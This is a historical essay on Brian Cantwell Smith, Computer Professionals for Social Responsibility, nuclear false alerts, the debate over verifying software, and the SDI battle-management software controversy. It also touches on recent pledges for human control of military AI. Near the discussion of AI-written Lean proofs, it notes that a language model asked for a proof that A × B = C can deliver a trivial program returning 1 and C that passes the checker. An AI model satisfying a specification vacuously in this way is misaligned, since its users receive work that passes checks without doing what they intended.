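# Brian Cantwell Smith, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility and the Strategic Defense Initiative

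## Nuclear false alerts and the founding of CPSR

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) was an American association of computer scientists, programmers and engineers that argued through the 1980s against entrusting decisions about nuclear war to computers. It grew out of discussions that began in 1981 at a Xerox research laboratory in Palo Alto, California, and lasted until 2013. Brian Cantwell Smith (1950–2025), a computer scientist and philosopher, was one of its founders and its first president. Its best-known target was the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield that President Ronald Reagan proposed in 1983, after the group had started. Its members worried at first that a system built to warn of nuclear attack might report one that was not happening, and that somebody might act on the report.

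### Launch on warning

By the late 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union each had more than a thousand long-range missiles in underground silos, as well as missiles on submarines and bombs on aircraft. A missile fired from Soviet territory would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast could take much less. Launch on warning is the policy of firing one's own missiles when sensors indicate an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed.

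The case for the policy starts from the fact that missile silos cannot move and the other side knows where they are. As missiles grew more accurate, planners in Washington had to consider that a first strike could destroy most of the silo force, and perhaps also the command posts needed to relay an order to retaliate. A president who waited for explosions to confirm an attack might have little left to retaliate with. Defenders of the policy put most weight on deterrence. They argue that a Soviet general who expects his warheads to fall on empty silos gains nothing by striking first, so if the policy works, it never has to be carried out. They also argue that the president, not a machine, still decides whether to launch, because the sensors only provide the warning.

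Critics replied that submarines at sea would survive a first strike, so the country could wait. Defenders answered that submarine missiles were then less accurate than those in silos, and that orders were harder to send to a submerged boat.

Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who worked with CPSR, wrote in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* that there would be minutes of warning at best. He accepted that nuclear forces could not function without fast computers to process warnings and control communications. He thought the increasing accuracy of missiles was pushing governments towards launch on warning, and he objected to that policy because it leaves hardly any time to tell whether a warning comes from an enemy or from a fault.

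### The false alerts of 1979 and 1980

He could point to recent cases. On 9 November 1979 someone fed a test tape of simulated attack data into a computer at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian headquarters that watches for attack. The tape was meant for exercising the missile warning system, but through human error the computer was connected to the operational alert system, which treated the simulated attack as real. During the six-minute alert, ten fighter aircraft took off from bases in the northern United States and Canada.

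The alerts of the following June had a different cause. According to Borning, at 1:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980 two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States appeared on the display at the command post of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles from a base near Omaha, Nebraska. Eighteen seconds later the display showed more. The staff telephoned NORAD, which had no indication of an attack. The screens cleared for a while and then showed launches of Soviet land-based missiles. Next the display at the Pentagon's command centre showed missiles launched from submarines.

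The duty controller in Nebraska ordered bomber crews to board their B-52s and start the engines, so that the aircraft could get away before warheads arrived. Missile crews went to a higher state of alert. In Hawaii, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off, ready to relay orders to warships. By then the officers assessing the warning had several reasons to doubt it, and they cancelled the alert after three minutes and twelve seconds.

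NORAD still did not know what had gone wrong. Its staff left the system unchanged, hoping the error would recur. It did, at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June, and the bomber crews again ran to their aircraft and started the engines.

Investigators eventually traced both alerts to a single failed chip in a computer in a communication system. To check that the line was working, the system constantly sent filler messages in the same form as a real attack message, with a zero in the field for the number of missiles detected. When the chip failed, it replaced the zeros with random numbers. Engineers already had standard techniques for detecting messages corrupted in transit, but the designers of this link had used none of them, which Borning calls a grave oversight. Some component will always fail in a large system, but this design allowed one failed chip to produce a false warning of a nuclear attack.

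A defender of the warning system could find some reassurance in these incidents. Officers saw screens full of missiles, did not believe them, checked with NORAD and stood their forces down in less than four minutes. Every step they had taken in the meantime was reversible. Engineers could also repair faults of this kind, and Borning agreed that up-to-date hardware and software methods would improve the system substantially. He also judged that the risk of one isolated computer or operator error causing a nuclear war was probably not significant compared with other dangers.

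Borning worried that a fault might coincide with an international crisis. If a chip fails when both sides are already on alert, officers have less reason to doubt their screens, and the other side may read their precautions as preparations for attack. Repairing each fault after it appears gives limited reassurance, because the next one tends to be of another kind. A radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon in 1960, a misplaced tape was to blame in 1979, and a chip failed in 1980. Borning added that people come to trust a complex system by using it for a long time under real conditions. For a nuclear warning system, that would mean living through many periods of extreme tension, which nobody could want.

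Launch on warning makes the disagreement sharper because it removes the time in which the officers of June 1980 corrected the mistake. A bomber crew can switch off its engines, but a missile cannot be recalled once fired.

### From a message at Xerox to an organisation

Severo Ornstein, who started the discussion that became CPSR, had spent his early career on systems of this sort. In the 1950s he wrote specifications and code for SAGE, the computerised air-defence network, and he was later the principal hardware designer of the machines that passed messages around the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1976 he moved to the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where researchers were developing the personal computer in close to its modern form. PARC also appealed to people with his views. According to *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020),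 the main scholarly history of CPSR, computer scientists knew PARC as a place to do research without pressure to apply for military funds.

Reagan's election in 1980 frightened Ornstein. In his memoir, *Computing in the Middle Ages* (2002), he writes that he emailed the PARC community in October 1981 to set out his concerns about nuclear war and announce a discussion group on the internal network. He was provoked by a series of statements by Alexander Haig that he thought irresponsible. Ornstein calls Haig the Secretary of Defense, but Haig was Secretary of State and Caspar Weinberger was Secretary of Defense.

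Colleagues at PARC did not talk politics at work, and sending the message took some nerve. Ornstein recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Severo Ornstein* (2015) that replies for and against came almost at once. Some people told him he had no business raising such things in the office, and others believed the country had to be strong. Those who shared his fears began to meet, and they were joined by graduate students and researchers from nearby Stanford University, other people from the computer industry, and local activists.

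Ornstein did not want an organisation at first because he expected overhead and wasted motion, as he explained in the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Severo Ornstein* (1990). He changed his mind because computing was closely tied to the arms race, and because the public saw computer people as wizards of a sort, much like doctors and priests, and might listen to them about the arms race when it would not listen to a shoe salesman.

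The group chose its name at a meeting in Palo Alto in the summer of 1982. In early 1983 it registered as a non-profit organisation, opened an office in Palo Alto and began publishing a newsletter. Reference works differ on when CPSR began because they count from different steps. For example, Stanford Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records* (2025) gives 1982, while their *Guide to the Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility Records* (2019) gives 1983, the year CPSR incorporated, and says organising started in 1981.

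CPSR's name echoed that of Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group dating from the 1960s. Finn and DuPont find that CPSR adopted the physicians' way of opposing nuclear war as professionals, by arguing from what they knew through their work, and also copied their network of local chapters. The Palo Alto chapter set CPSR's national agenda in the early years.

Ornstein came to think that copying the structure may have been a mistake. He told the Computer History Museum that doctors live everywhere, whereas the computer people he had in mind clustered around Palo Alto, Boston and a few other places, and he could not think who would run a chapter in Montana. CPSR still grew for a time, and at its peak in 1988–89 it had twenty-one chapters and 3,100 paying members.

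CPSR members took some professional risk, though less than union organisers in the chip factories a few miles away. PARC's managers neither supported their staff's activism nor threatened them over it. One major conference for computer professionals refused CPSR a booth, and some members lost opportunities in a field funded largely by the military.

### Smith and the other founders

Smith was new to California when these events began. According to the University of Toronto's *In Memoriam*, PARC invited him to work there while he was finishing a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His dissertation described 3-LISP, a programming language in which programs could represent and reason about their own operations. The philosophical question behind this work, how the symbols in a computer come to be about anything, soon bore on what he said about weapons. He stayed at PARC until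 1996 and taught philosophy at Stanford as an adjunct professor.

The University of Toronto's faculty profile, *Brian Cantwell Smith*, describes him as "a founder and first President" of CPSR, and he was one of several founders. Ornstein called himself "the founder" in 1990, with good reason, since he sent the first message and chaired the organisation for years. Smith's presidency was a separate office. In 1982 Smith circulated the General Statement, which explained the group to outsiders, after members had argued over the text at their meetings. In an advertisement prepared that year for the *San Jose Mercury News*, the group stated its belief that a computer failure, a human error, or both together could start a nuclear war by accident. The false alerts had included one caused by a computer failure and one caused by a human error. Terry Winograd was president by the autumn of 1989.

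Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, had previously belonged to Computer People for Peace and joined the Palo Alto discussions early. Lucy Suchman, a colleague and close friend of Smith's at PARC, co-directed the Palo Alto chapter with John Larson. She often led the internal debates, including one about whether to oppose military computing as wrong or as unworkable.

Laura Gould, a computer scientist at PARC who was married to Ornstein, is easier to overlook because her work was largely administrative. Ornstein writes that the two of them spent several years building and running CPSR and trying to put it on a stable financial footing. They had meant to move to Europe after retiring from PARC, but stayed because there was nobody else to keep the organisation going. CPSR later gave the couple its annual award for social responsibility.

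### Two programmes of 1983

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was one of two new subjects for CPSR in 1983, the year it incorporated. Reagan announced the research programme that became SDI in March. It aimed to develop automatic defences against Soviet missiles, and the press soon called it "Star Wars". Reagan presented it as a way to make nuclear missiles useless instead of relying on the threat of retaliation. The programme cost about $22 billion over eight years.

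The Strategic Computing Initiative (SCI) was a separate and much smaller programme, at about $1 billion over ten years. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research-funding agency, began it in 1983 to advance artificial intelligence and the machines to run it. Its initial applications were a self-driving vehicle, an automated assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage a naval battle group.

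The similar names have caused confusion ever since. The Public Sphere Project's *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, the notice that announced the end of the organisation, wrongly states that CPSR started in 1981 to question the SCI, which did not yet exist. The founders came together over the danger of nuclear war, and the two programmes later gave them something more definite to examine.

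In 1984, Ornstein, Smith and Suchman published a critique of the Strategic Computing Initiative in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They wrote that artificial intelligence systems, like all computer systems, may act inappropriately in situations nobody anticipated. Finn and DuPont quote their conclusion that, because this limit on reliability is fundamental, such systems should not make decisions where the consequences could be devastating.

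## Smith's argument that a program proved correct can still fail

On 5 October 1960 an American early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported that a large group of Soviet missiles was heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar's signals back to earth. According to Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, the warning reached NORAD with a stated certainty of 99.9 per cent. Accounts of the next few minutes conflict, with some describing officers calmly checking the system and others describing something close to panic. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80* (2012) states that the officers quickly understood the report to be false. Engineers had a reliable fix within weeks.

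Smith opened *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) with this episode. He had written the paper for a symposium in Budapest on unintentional nuclear war, part of a congress of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. As he told the story, the officers disbelieved the warning because they knew from sources other than the radar that international tension was fairly low, the system was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

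The Defense Department had by then spent many millions of dollars on program verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program is "correct". Smith asked whether such a proof would have prevented the trouble with the moon, and whether people could feel safer if every program in a launch-on-warning system had one. He answered no, and he thought the answer would stay the same however good the proofs became. Computer scientists in 1985 could verify programs of a few hundred lines at most, but his argument did not depend on that limit.

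### Programs, models and the world

The designers of a computer system start from a model, a simplified description of the part of the world the system will deal with. Smith gave the example of a system that gives drugs to patients. Its designers might treat the rate at which a patient absorbs a drug as proportional to body weight, and would ignore the patient's taste in music. Every model has to leave things out, because nobody can calculate with everything. Most omissions do no harm, but some do. Cyclists get stuck at automatic traffic lights because the detectors under the road respond to metal, and a bicycle does not contain enough to trigger them.

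A program relies on a simplified model, but its actions affect the real world. A drug pump, for example, may use a simplified model of a patient, but it injects a real person. Smith thought this was true of people as well as computers, since both act in the whole world using partial descriptions of it. Both can also use feedback to find out how good a description was. If an industrial robot reaches for a wheel and misses, its sensors can detect the miss and it can try again. But feedback helps only if they can recover from the first mistake, which might be impossible after a mistaken launch.

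To verify a program, computer scientists also need a specification, which states formally what the program should do but not how. For a milk round, the specification might require one delivery to each shop by the shortest total route, while the program would list the turns. The proof shows that any system that follows the program will satisfy the specification. The program and the specification are both written in terms of the same model. Suppose the designers at Thule had assumed that any large object coming over the horizon from the right direction was a missile. The specification would have required an alarm for any such object, the program would have raised one, and the proof would have succeeded, even though the rising moon could also set off the alarm.

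Logicians had a mathematical theory, called model theory, of how a program or description corresponds to its model, but nobody had a theory of how the model corresponds to the world. Smith believed that real systems commonly fail because their models don't match the world. He wanted computer scientists to drop the word "correctness" and call the result of a proof "relative consistency", because a proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree. He wrote that continuing to call it correctness was "somewhere between misleading and immoral".

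Simulation has the same gap. Engineers who cannot test a system in real use often run it against a simulated world, but they must also build that world from a model. If they forgot the moon, the simulated attack will not include it. Only real use, with room to fail, would test the model itself, and Smith, like Borning, saw that nobody could get such experience with nuclear war.

### Writing down what is wanted

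Some failures come from a specification that does not match what its author had in mind, rather than from the outside world. Smith's example was a program to factor a number, specified as follows: given C, produce A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer writes a program that tries pairs in turn until one works, and proves that it meets the specification. Then somebody enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. This answer satisfies the specification, since 1 × 14 = 14, and the program will return 1 and the original number every time.

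The specification's writer meant to rule out 1 but forgot to say so. A revised specification adds that A ≠ 1 and B ≠ 1, but now the program may return −1 and −14, whose product is also 14. Smith stopped there. If the next revision requires whole numbers greater than 1, the program can return only 2 and 7 for 14, in either order. But no program can meet that specification for 13, because 13 is prime. The writer has to decide what should happen in that case, perhaps a message that the number is prime.

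Factoring is an easy case because everyone agrees on what it is. Smith also imagined ordering a refrigerator from a supplier. The contract might require an internal temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, power of no more than 200 watts and a cost below $100. The supplier could meet these terms and still deliver a refrigerator that flung projectiles across the kitchen when the door opened. The customer could also put a working toaster inside and complain about the temperature. People who write contracts rely on common sense to fill in what they leave out, and computer programs of the time had none.

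With weapons it may not even be clear whose intention counts. Smith imagined a chain of instructions that begins with citizens who want peace and a president who takes this to mean a strong defence. It ends with a technician who must write a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four volts on a particular wire. Even if the technician does the job perfectly, the citizens may still not get what they wanted.

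### The same few seconds

Smith did not think it was enough for a person to take the decision instead of a machine. He argued that people also reason from partial models, so we should be uneasy, for very similar reasons, about a plan for either a machine or a person to decide within seconds to annihilate Europe. He suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow weapons systems down.

His argument still needs a reason why more time would help, since if all reasoning is partial, an hour's reasoning is partial too. Time may help because people need it to collect and think about facts from outside a system's model. The officers of 1960, for example, could compare the radar's report with Khrushchev's whereabouts. In the false alert of November 1979, according to an account by Robert Gates that the National Security Archive reprints, the national security adviser was a minute away from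 telephoning the president when he learned that other warning systems showed no launches. With a shorter deadline, the false warning would have gone to the president even though a person was still in charge.

Even when people have time to intervene, they do not always improve matters. Smith mentioned the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where the designers had left a good deal to the operators, who took the wrong action. He thought designers faced a dilemma. They can leave people out and predict the system's behavior more confidently, or include them so that somebody can override its mistakes.

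Governments have since promised to include them. In November 2024 the United States and China affirmed that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a UN General Assembly resolution from that December, quotes this pledge and a similar one by Britain and France, and demands human control and oversight of all nuclear command systems. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but no nuclear-armed state voted for it. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), the United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored the possible benefits of AI in these systems, while Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first.

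The most recent promise is broader and vaguer. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how this will work.

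These pledges are about who decides, but Smith was at least as worried about how much time that person would have. The General Assembly listed "shortened action and response windows" among its concerns, but the paragraphs requesting action from states call for human control, not more time. An officer who approved a computer's recommendation within ninety seconds would satisfy Bessent's wording. RSIS adds that a recommendation from an AI system can look more objective than a colleague's opinion, so operators under pressure may rely on it too heavily. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could speed up a crisis and overwhelm the people in charge with information.

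Human control is still worth having. People who defend it often think of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's report of an American launch was false. Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026) recalls his case but argues that a person's presence does not remove the dangers of AI weapons. Petrov could use his judgment because he had some time and was free to doubt the screen. Wright's 2015 recommendation to take American missiles off the high alert that allows a launch within minutes would be closer to Smith's proposal. Even the narrower promise of human control is not yet firm. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not formally committed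 to renouncing one.

A serious argument against slowing down is that the attacker sets the pace. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave the example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that left the United States ninety seconds to respond. In remarks reported by SecurityWeek, he said that a human operator might not be able to make out the target by eye, and that automatic interception would carry little risk because it would happen in space, against an object that was already attacking. He had asked the AI company Anthropic about a similar scenario, in which its model Claude would help shoot down an incoming missile, according to a defence official whose account appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Michael assumes that the object is a missile, but the warning system at Thule mistook the moon for a missile attack. Still, firing an interceptor at the moon would only waste the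 interceptor, so Smith's argument is much stronger against automatic retaliation than against automatic defence.

### The verifiers' reply

Smith conceded that proofs are useful, because constructing one forces programmers to set out their model explicitly, and they find many bugs along the way. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin thought Smith should have conceded much more. In *Limiting Program Verification* (1996), Ladkin wrote that he would sleep more easily if somebody really had proved all these systems correct. Almost everybody in software engineering already knew that a proof does not guarantee that a program will do what people intend, and there was a large technical literature on the problem.

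Ladkin objected mainly to the claim that every system rests on a model that distorts its subject. A statement that a bowl holds five oranges leaves out their colour and taste, but it can still be true. When a program only has to compute a mathematical function, such as the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers, the requirement is itself mathematical, and engineers can establish that it is right. Smith had allowed that the relation between model and world is relatively unproblematic in mathematics, and Ladkin took this as an admission that Smith's argument does not apply to some programs.

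He also asked how anybody could tell a good model from a bad one if people dealt only with models. Engineers know that the object in their wind tunnel is a model of an aeroplane because they can look at the aeroplane. If they can observe the world directly, they can sometimes describe it directly in the specification.

Ladkin recommended stating assumptions about the parts of a system that nobody can prove anything about. Hardware will sometimes break, so engineers can prove that either the hardware has failed or the system meets its requirement. If the system then misbehaves, they know to send for a hardware engineer rather than a programmer. For human operators, a specification can state that if the crew follow the manual, the aircraft will behave in a certain way. Ladkin thought such a specification could be as rigorous as any other, though he admitted that it is harder to make sure the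 crew follow the manual.

This is a good reply to the most general form of Smith's argument, but it leaves the nuclear case mostly unanswered. Ladkin agreed that requirements are the weak point, and he named the missile early-warning system as a case where engineers may be unable to establish precisely that the system does what its users intend. The example of the oranges doesn't fully deal with Thule either. As Wright observes, the radar correctly detected something big coming over the horizon in the right place for a Soviet attack. That description was true, but it left out what mattered. Stating assumptions helps here only if somebody thinks to state the relevant one. But verification does at least encourage people to write their assumptions down, and a reviewer who read "every large object in this position is a missile" might well have thought of the moon.

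Proofs now also cover programs far longer than the few hundred lines of 1985. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues described a proof covering about 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system. They found 144 defects that testing had missed. They also listed their assumptions, including that the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine code) was correct and that the hardware worked. Later researchers removed the need to assume a correct compiler by checking the machine code itself. This work makes Smith's doubts about scale look much weaker, and it shows that researchers can go on to check assumptions that have been written down.

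The proof for seL4 took about twenty person-years. AI has begun to reduce that labor. By 2026 language models were writing long proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring verification into ordinary software development. He expected the specification to become the hard part, since people would still have to know that the properties they had proved were the ones they cared about. Smith's factoring example illustrates this difficulty, because a model asked for a program with a proof that A × B = C can supply one that always returns 1 and C, and the checker will accept the proof.

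### Responsibility and judgment

Smith expected somebody to suggest building responsibility into the computers themselves. In 1985 he did not call this impossible, but he noted that people can act responsibly without knowing what responsibility consists of, and he judged AI to be about as far from it as mosquitoes were from flying to the moon. He was describing the AI of 1985, and today's systems hold fluent conversations, write complex code and prove difficult theorems. Smith returned to the subject in his 2019 book, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, where he called what computers do well "reckoning", meaning calculation, and contrasted it with "judgment", a kind of deliberation grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. A system with judgment would have to care about the world it was dealing with, and he thought no approach to AI had begun to work out how to build one.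 Mitchell (2026), in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, counts the recent successes as reckoning and thinks Smith is still right. His friend Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the University of Toronto that the two of them "completely disagreed on the nature of intelligence", and that he believes chatbots understand what they are saying in the same way people do. Even if Hinton is right about understanding, chatbots may still not care what happens, and Smith had argued in 1985 that even a truly responsible machine would make mistakes, as responsible people do.

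## Could the software of the missile shield be trusted?

Reagan's shield would have had about half an hour to stop an attack. According to the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), a long-range missile burns its engines for only a few minutes, while it is hot, fragile and easy to see. It then releases a carrier that sends about ten warheads on slightly different paths, perhaps with decoys among them. These coast through space for twenty to thirty minutes. The defence may then have a final forty seconds to hit a warhead as it comes down through the atmosphere. Planners wanted at least one layer of defence for each stage, with many of the sensors and weapons in orbit.

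Battle management software would have coordinated the layers. It would have had to recognise an attack, track every object, tell warheads from decoys, assign targets to weapons and check whether each shot had worked. It would have had to do most of this without human help, because people would have been too slow.

In 1983 a government team under James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, studied whether such a defence was feasible. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1985), in a letter defending the programme, cited the team's estimate that the software would need six to ten million instructions. Some critics spoke of a hundred million lines. The combat software on the Navy's Aegis ships had about two million instructions, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study written for Congress. Size is a poor measure of difficulty, but Fletcher's team also concluded that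 the task "far exceeds in complexity and difficulty any that has yet been accomplished".

### Parnas and the case against

CPSR argued that nobody could make code this complex trustworthy, because nobody could fully test it under a real attack until a nuclear war began. According to Finn and DuPont, the group added in its 1987 training packet for speakers that an enemy might defeat the system with a form of attack its designers had not expected.

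CPSR's most useful ally was David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada. He had spent more than twenty years on software engineering research and eight on software for military aircraft. He sat on a panel that advised the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), the Pentagon office in charge of SDI, on computing for battle management. On 28 June 1985 he resigned and submitted eight short essays explaining why the software would not be trustworthy. He did not object to defence work and did not share all of CPSR's views, but CPSR circulated his essays.

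Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, attributed the problem to a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. In most machines, a small change in the input produces a small change in the output. Scott Rosenberg, discussing the essays on his blog Wordyard in 2007, gave the example of a radio's volume knob. Anyone who knows that 2 is soft and 10 is loud can guess how loud 6 will be. A program moves between separate states, and its behaviour in one may be no guide to its behaviour in the next. Computer hardware also has many states, but engineers build it from copies of small circuits that they can test completely. Software seldom has such repetition, and complete testing is impractical even for simple programs. The Office of Technology Assessment cites a calculation that testing every addition on an eight-digit calculator, at one a second, would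 take about 1.3 billion years.

Programmers rely on trial and error. They release a program when they are finding new mistakes slowly enough, and users find the rest. Parnas recalled that the Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter to make corrections, and that soldiers in Vietnam had debugging notes on the walls of their computer trucks. The shield's programmers could not have tested their software realistically beforehand, and they would have had no time to repair it during the battle. They would also have had to write it for targets and decoys they had never observed, and for a network that the enemy might partly destroy. The program would have had to meet strict deadlines even though nobody could predict how heavy its workload would become.

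Parnas then considered three technologies that people hoped would help. One was artificial intelligence, where a popular method was to interview experts and turn their rules of thumb into a program. He found that such programs handled the obvious cases but failed unpredictably on others. He also doubted that anybody could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight, so there might be no expert to interview for the shield.

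"Automatic programming" meant having a computer produce the program from a specification. Parnas pointed out that the phrase had been used since the 1940s for each new programming language that spared programmers some detail, and that people also make mistakes in specifications. He saw obstacles to program verification besides the length of the program. In twenty years he had come across only one attempt to prove that a program would still get the right answer after a hardware failure, and it relied on extremely unrealistic assumptions. Nobody had a specification of the shield worth proving a program against, either. Smith had reached a similar conclusion from his argument about models.

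Parnas wrote that he could not build the system even if he were given the job and all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect twenty more years of research to change that. Advances in AI and verification have since made some of his technical doubts outdated, but even a better programmer, human or AI, would still need to know what the enemy's decoys will look like.

### The case for building it

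McCarthy, who taught at Stanford, was one of the founders of artificial intelligence research and had helped to invent program verification. He drafted several replies to the critics in the summer of 1985. In the letter, dated 31 July, he offered as a counterexample the program that AT&T used when the telephone network changed to electronic switching. It had 50 million lines of code and 14,000 interconnections, compared with an estimated 4,500 interconnections for SDI, and he wrote that it had worked well from the start. Engineers often write programs for emergencies too dangerous to stage. They can prove parts of these programs correct and test the whole in simulated battles harsher than a real one. In a draft *Statement on SDI* (1985) a week later, he added that no principle of computer science limits how many lines of correct code people can write.

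He was right about the principle, but Parnas had argued from experience and claimed no such theorem. The telephone example is weaker than it looks. Even the size of the AT&T program is uncertain, because McCarthy had put it at about ten million lines in one of his July drafts. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the long-distance network had become highly dependable only after extensive use and modification. Telephone engineers can also predict their traffic, and a customer who is cut off can dial again.

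McCarthy made better arguments in his notes, *Computing for SDI* (1985). He observed that a defence does not have to be perfect to deter an attack. He also pointed out that Soviet decoys and other devices for getting past the shield would themselves depend on untried software that was hard to debug.

McCarthy and Parnas agreed that nobody yet knew the requirements. McCarthy thought this made it far too early to predict failure, since the designers had not even chosen the sensors and weapons. That is a fair objection to any firm figure for the size of the program. But choosing the weapons would settle only the requirements that depended on American equipment. Parnas expected the rest to stay open, because the Soviets could alter their missiles up to the day of the battle.

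The panel that Parnas had left, which took the name Eastport Study Group, gave the most detailed answer. It reported in December 1985 that the software was within reach of technology that could be developed in the next several years. Its members agreed with Parnas that software of this size would contain errors and that no full-scale test was possible short of war. They also did not expect artificial intelligence, automatic programming or verification to be sufficient.

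The Eastport Study Group blamed the design. The contractors it heard from had laid out the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as an accessory that would cost less than 5 per cent of the total. The resulting systems needed every part to share information about the whole battle. The group proposed small battle groups of satellites that would mostly act on what their own sensors detected. Two battle groups might sometimes fire at the same missile, but preliminary simulations suggested that this would take only about 20 per cent more shots than perfect coordination.

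In return, engineers could test one group and infer how the rest would behave. The panel compared this with how planners judge offensive missiles. If a missile has hit its target in 16 tests out of 20, they expect about 80 per cent of such missiles to hit in a war, because one missile's failure does not normally cause another's. Similarly, a satellite that lost its data would not make its neighbours fail. Different companies could also supply different groups, so a mistake in one company's program would be unlikely to appear in all of them.

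This is a strong reply to Parnas because it makes the problem smaller and does not depend on better programmers. But it requires the groups to fail independently. If they all run the same program, they all contain its errors, and an unforeseen decoy could fool them all at once. Using several programs reduces the danger but creates other difficulties. The space shuttle carried four computers running one program and a fifth running another as a backup. The backup once failed to synchronise with the others, which delayed the launch by a day.

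Frederick Brooks had written *The Mythical Man-Month*, the best-known book on why large software projects go wrong. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment, he said he saw "no reason why we could not build" the software with the engineering methods of the day. In a 1987 article, he argued that no invention in sight would do for software what the transistor had done for hardware. His disagreement with Parnas was therefore about what a capable team could do with the tools, not about the tools themselves.

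### How good a shield has to be

Reagan had asked scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and Parnas judged the software by that goal. The SDIO told the Office of Technology Assessment that neither it nor, in its view, Reagan had ever aimed at a leakproof shield. It planned to build the system in phases. The first might stop between a few warheads and a modest fraction of them, which the SDIO thought enough to make Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed. The software could serve this purpose without the Americans being certain that it worked, as long as the Soviets could not rely on it failing.

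A partial defence can also save more targets by choosing which warheads to intercept. The Office of Technology Assessment imagined 2,000 warheads aimed at 1,000 targets, with one warhead aimed at each of 500 targets and three at each of the rest. The defender has 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If the computers assign them to warheads at random, about 312 targets survive. If the computers first protect the targets facing a single warhead, 500 interceptors save 500 targets. The other 500 interceptors, at three per target, can save another 166, for a total of 666, more than twice as many as with random assignment.

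But to do this, the software must work out where each warhead is going while the warheads are still in space, and must not mistake decoys for warheads. The Eastport Study Group valued this kind of coordination but admitted that it would be difficult to test directly and engineers would have to rely on simulation. So the most efficient partial defence depends on some of the software that is hardest to check.

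The dispute over independence can be illustrated with made-up numbers. Suppose 10,000 warheads are on their way and each of three layers stops 80 per cent of those that reach it. If the layers fail independently, 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 80 warheads get through. Now suppose all three layers share some software, and there is a 5 per cent chance that a fault in it disables them all. The expected number that get through becomes 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 10,000 = 576.

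| Design | Warheads getting through if there is no shared fault | Expected number getting through |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers, 5% chance of a shared fault | 80 | 576 |
| Four layers, 5% chance of a shared fault | 16 | 515 |
| Three layers, 1% chance of a shared fault | 80 | 179 |

Adding a layer of weapons helps much less than making the shared fault rarer, which supports the Eastport Study Group's advice to design the system around its software. But the figure of 576 warheads getting through is an average of two possible outcomes, in which either 80 arrive or all 10,000 do. A 95% chance that the attack would largely fail would probably deter a Soviet general, but an American president who had given up the country's own missiles because of the shield would face a 5% chance of losing everything. Whether the software is good enough therefore depends on what else the country would give up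 once it had the shield.

The calculation also assumes that the fault would occur by chance. An enemy who discovered it could plan the attack around it, and the 5 per cent figure would then mean very little. The Soviets could also have jammed the communications, attacked the satellites or changed their decoys. The Americans could have revised their software in response, but each revision might introduce new errors. McCarthy's point about the enemy's programs still applies, though the attacker has the advantage of choosing when to begin.

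### The assessment of 1988

Congress had asked the Office of Technology Assessment to examine whether the software was feasible. The office's advisers included Parnas, Charles Seitz and Victor Vyssotsky. Seitz had done much of the work on the Eastport report, and the Eastport group had given Vyssotsky particular thanks for his advice. The office alone was responsible for its conclusions.

*SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* found a "significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically in its first real war. A catastrophic failure meant performing at a tenth of the expected level or less, so a shield designed to stop 10,000 warheads would stop at most 1,000. The report gave no figure for the probability and explained that "significant" meant large enough to take seriously. The Los Angeles Times, under the headline *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work*, reported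 that the system "likely" would fail, a stronger claim.

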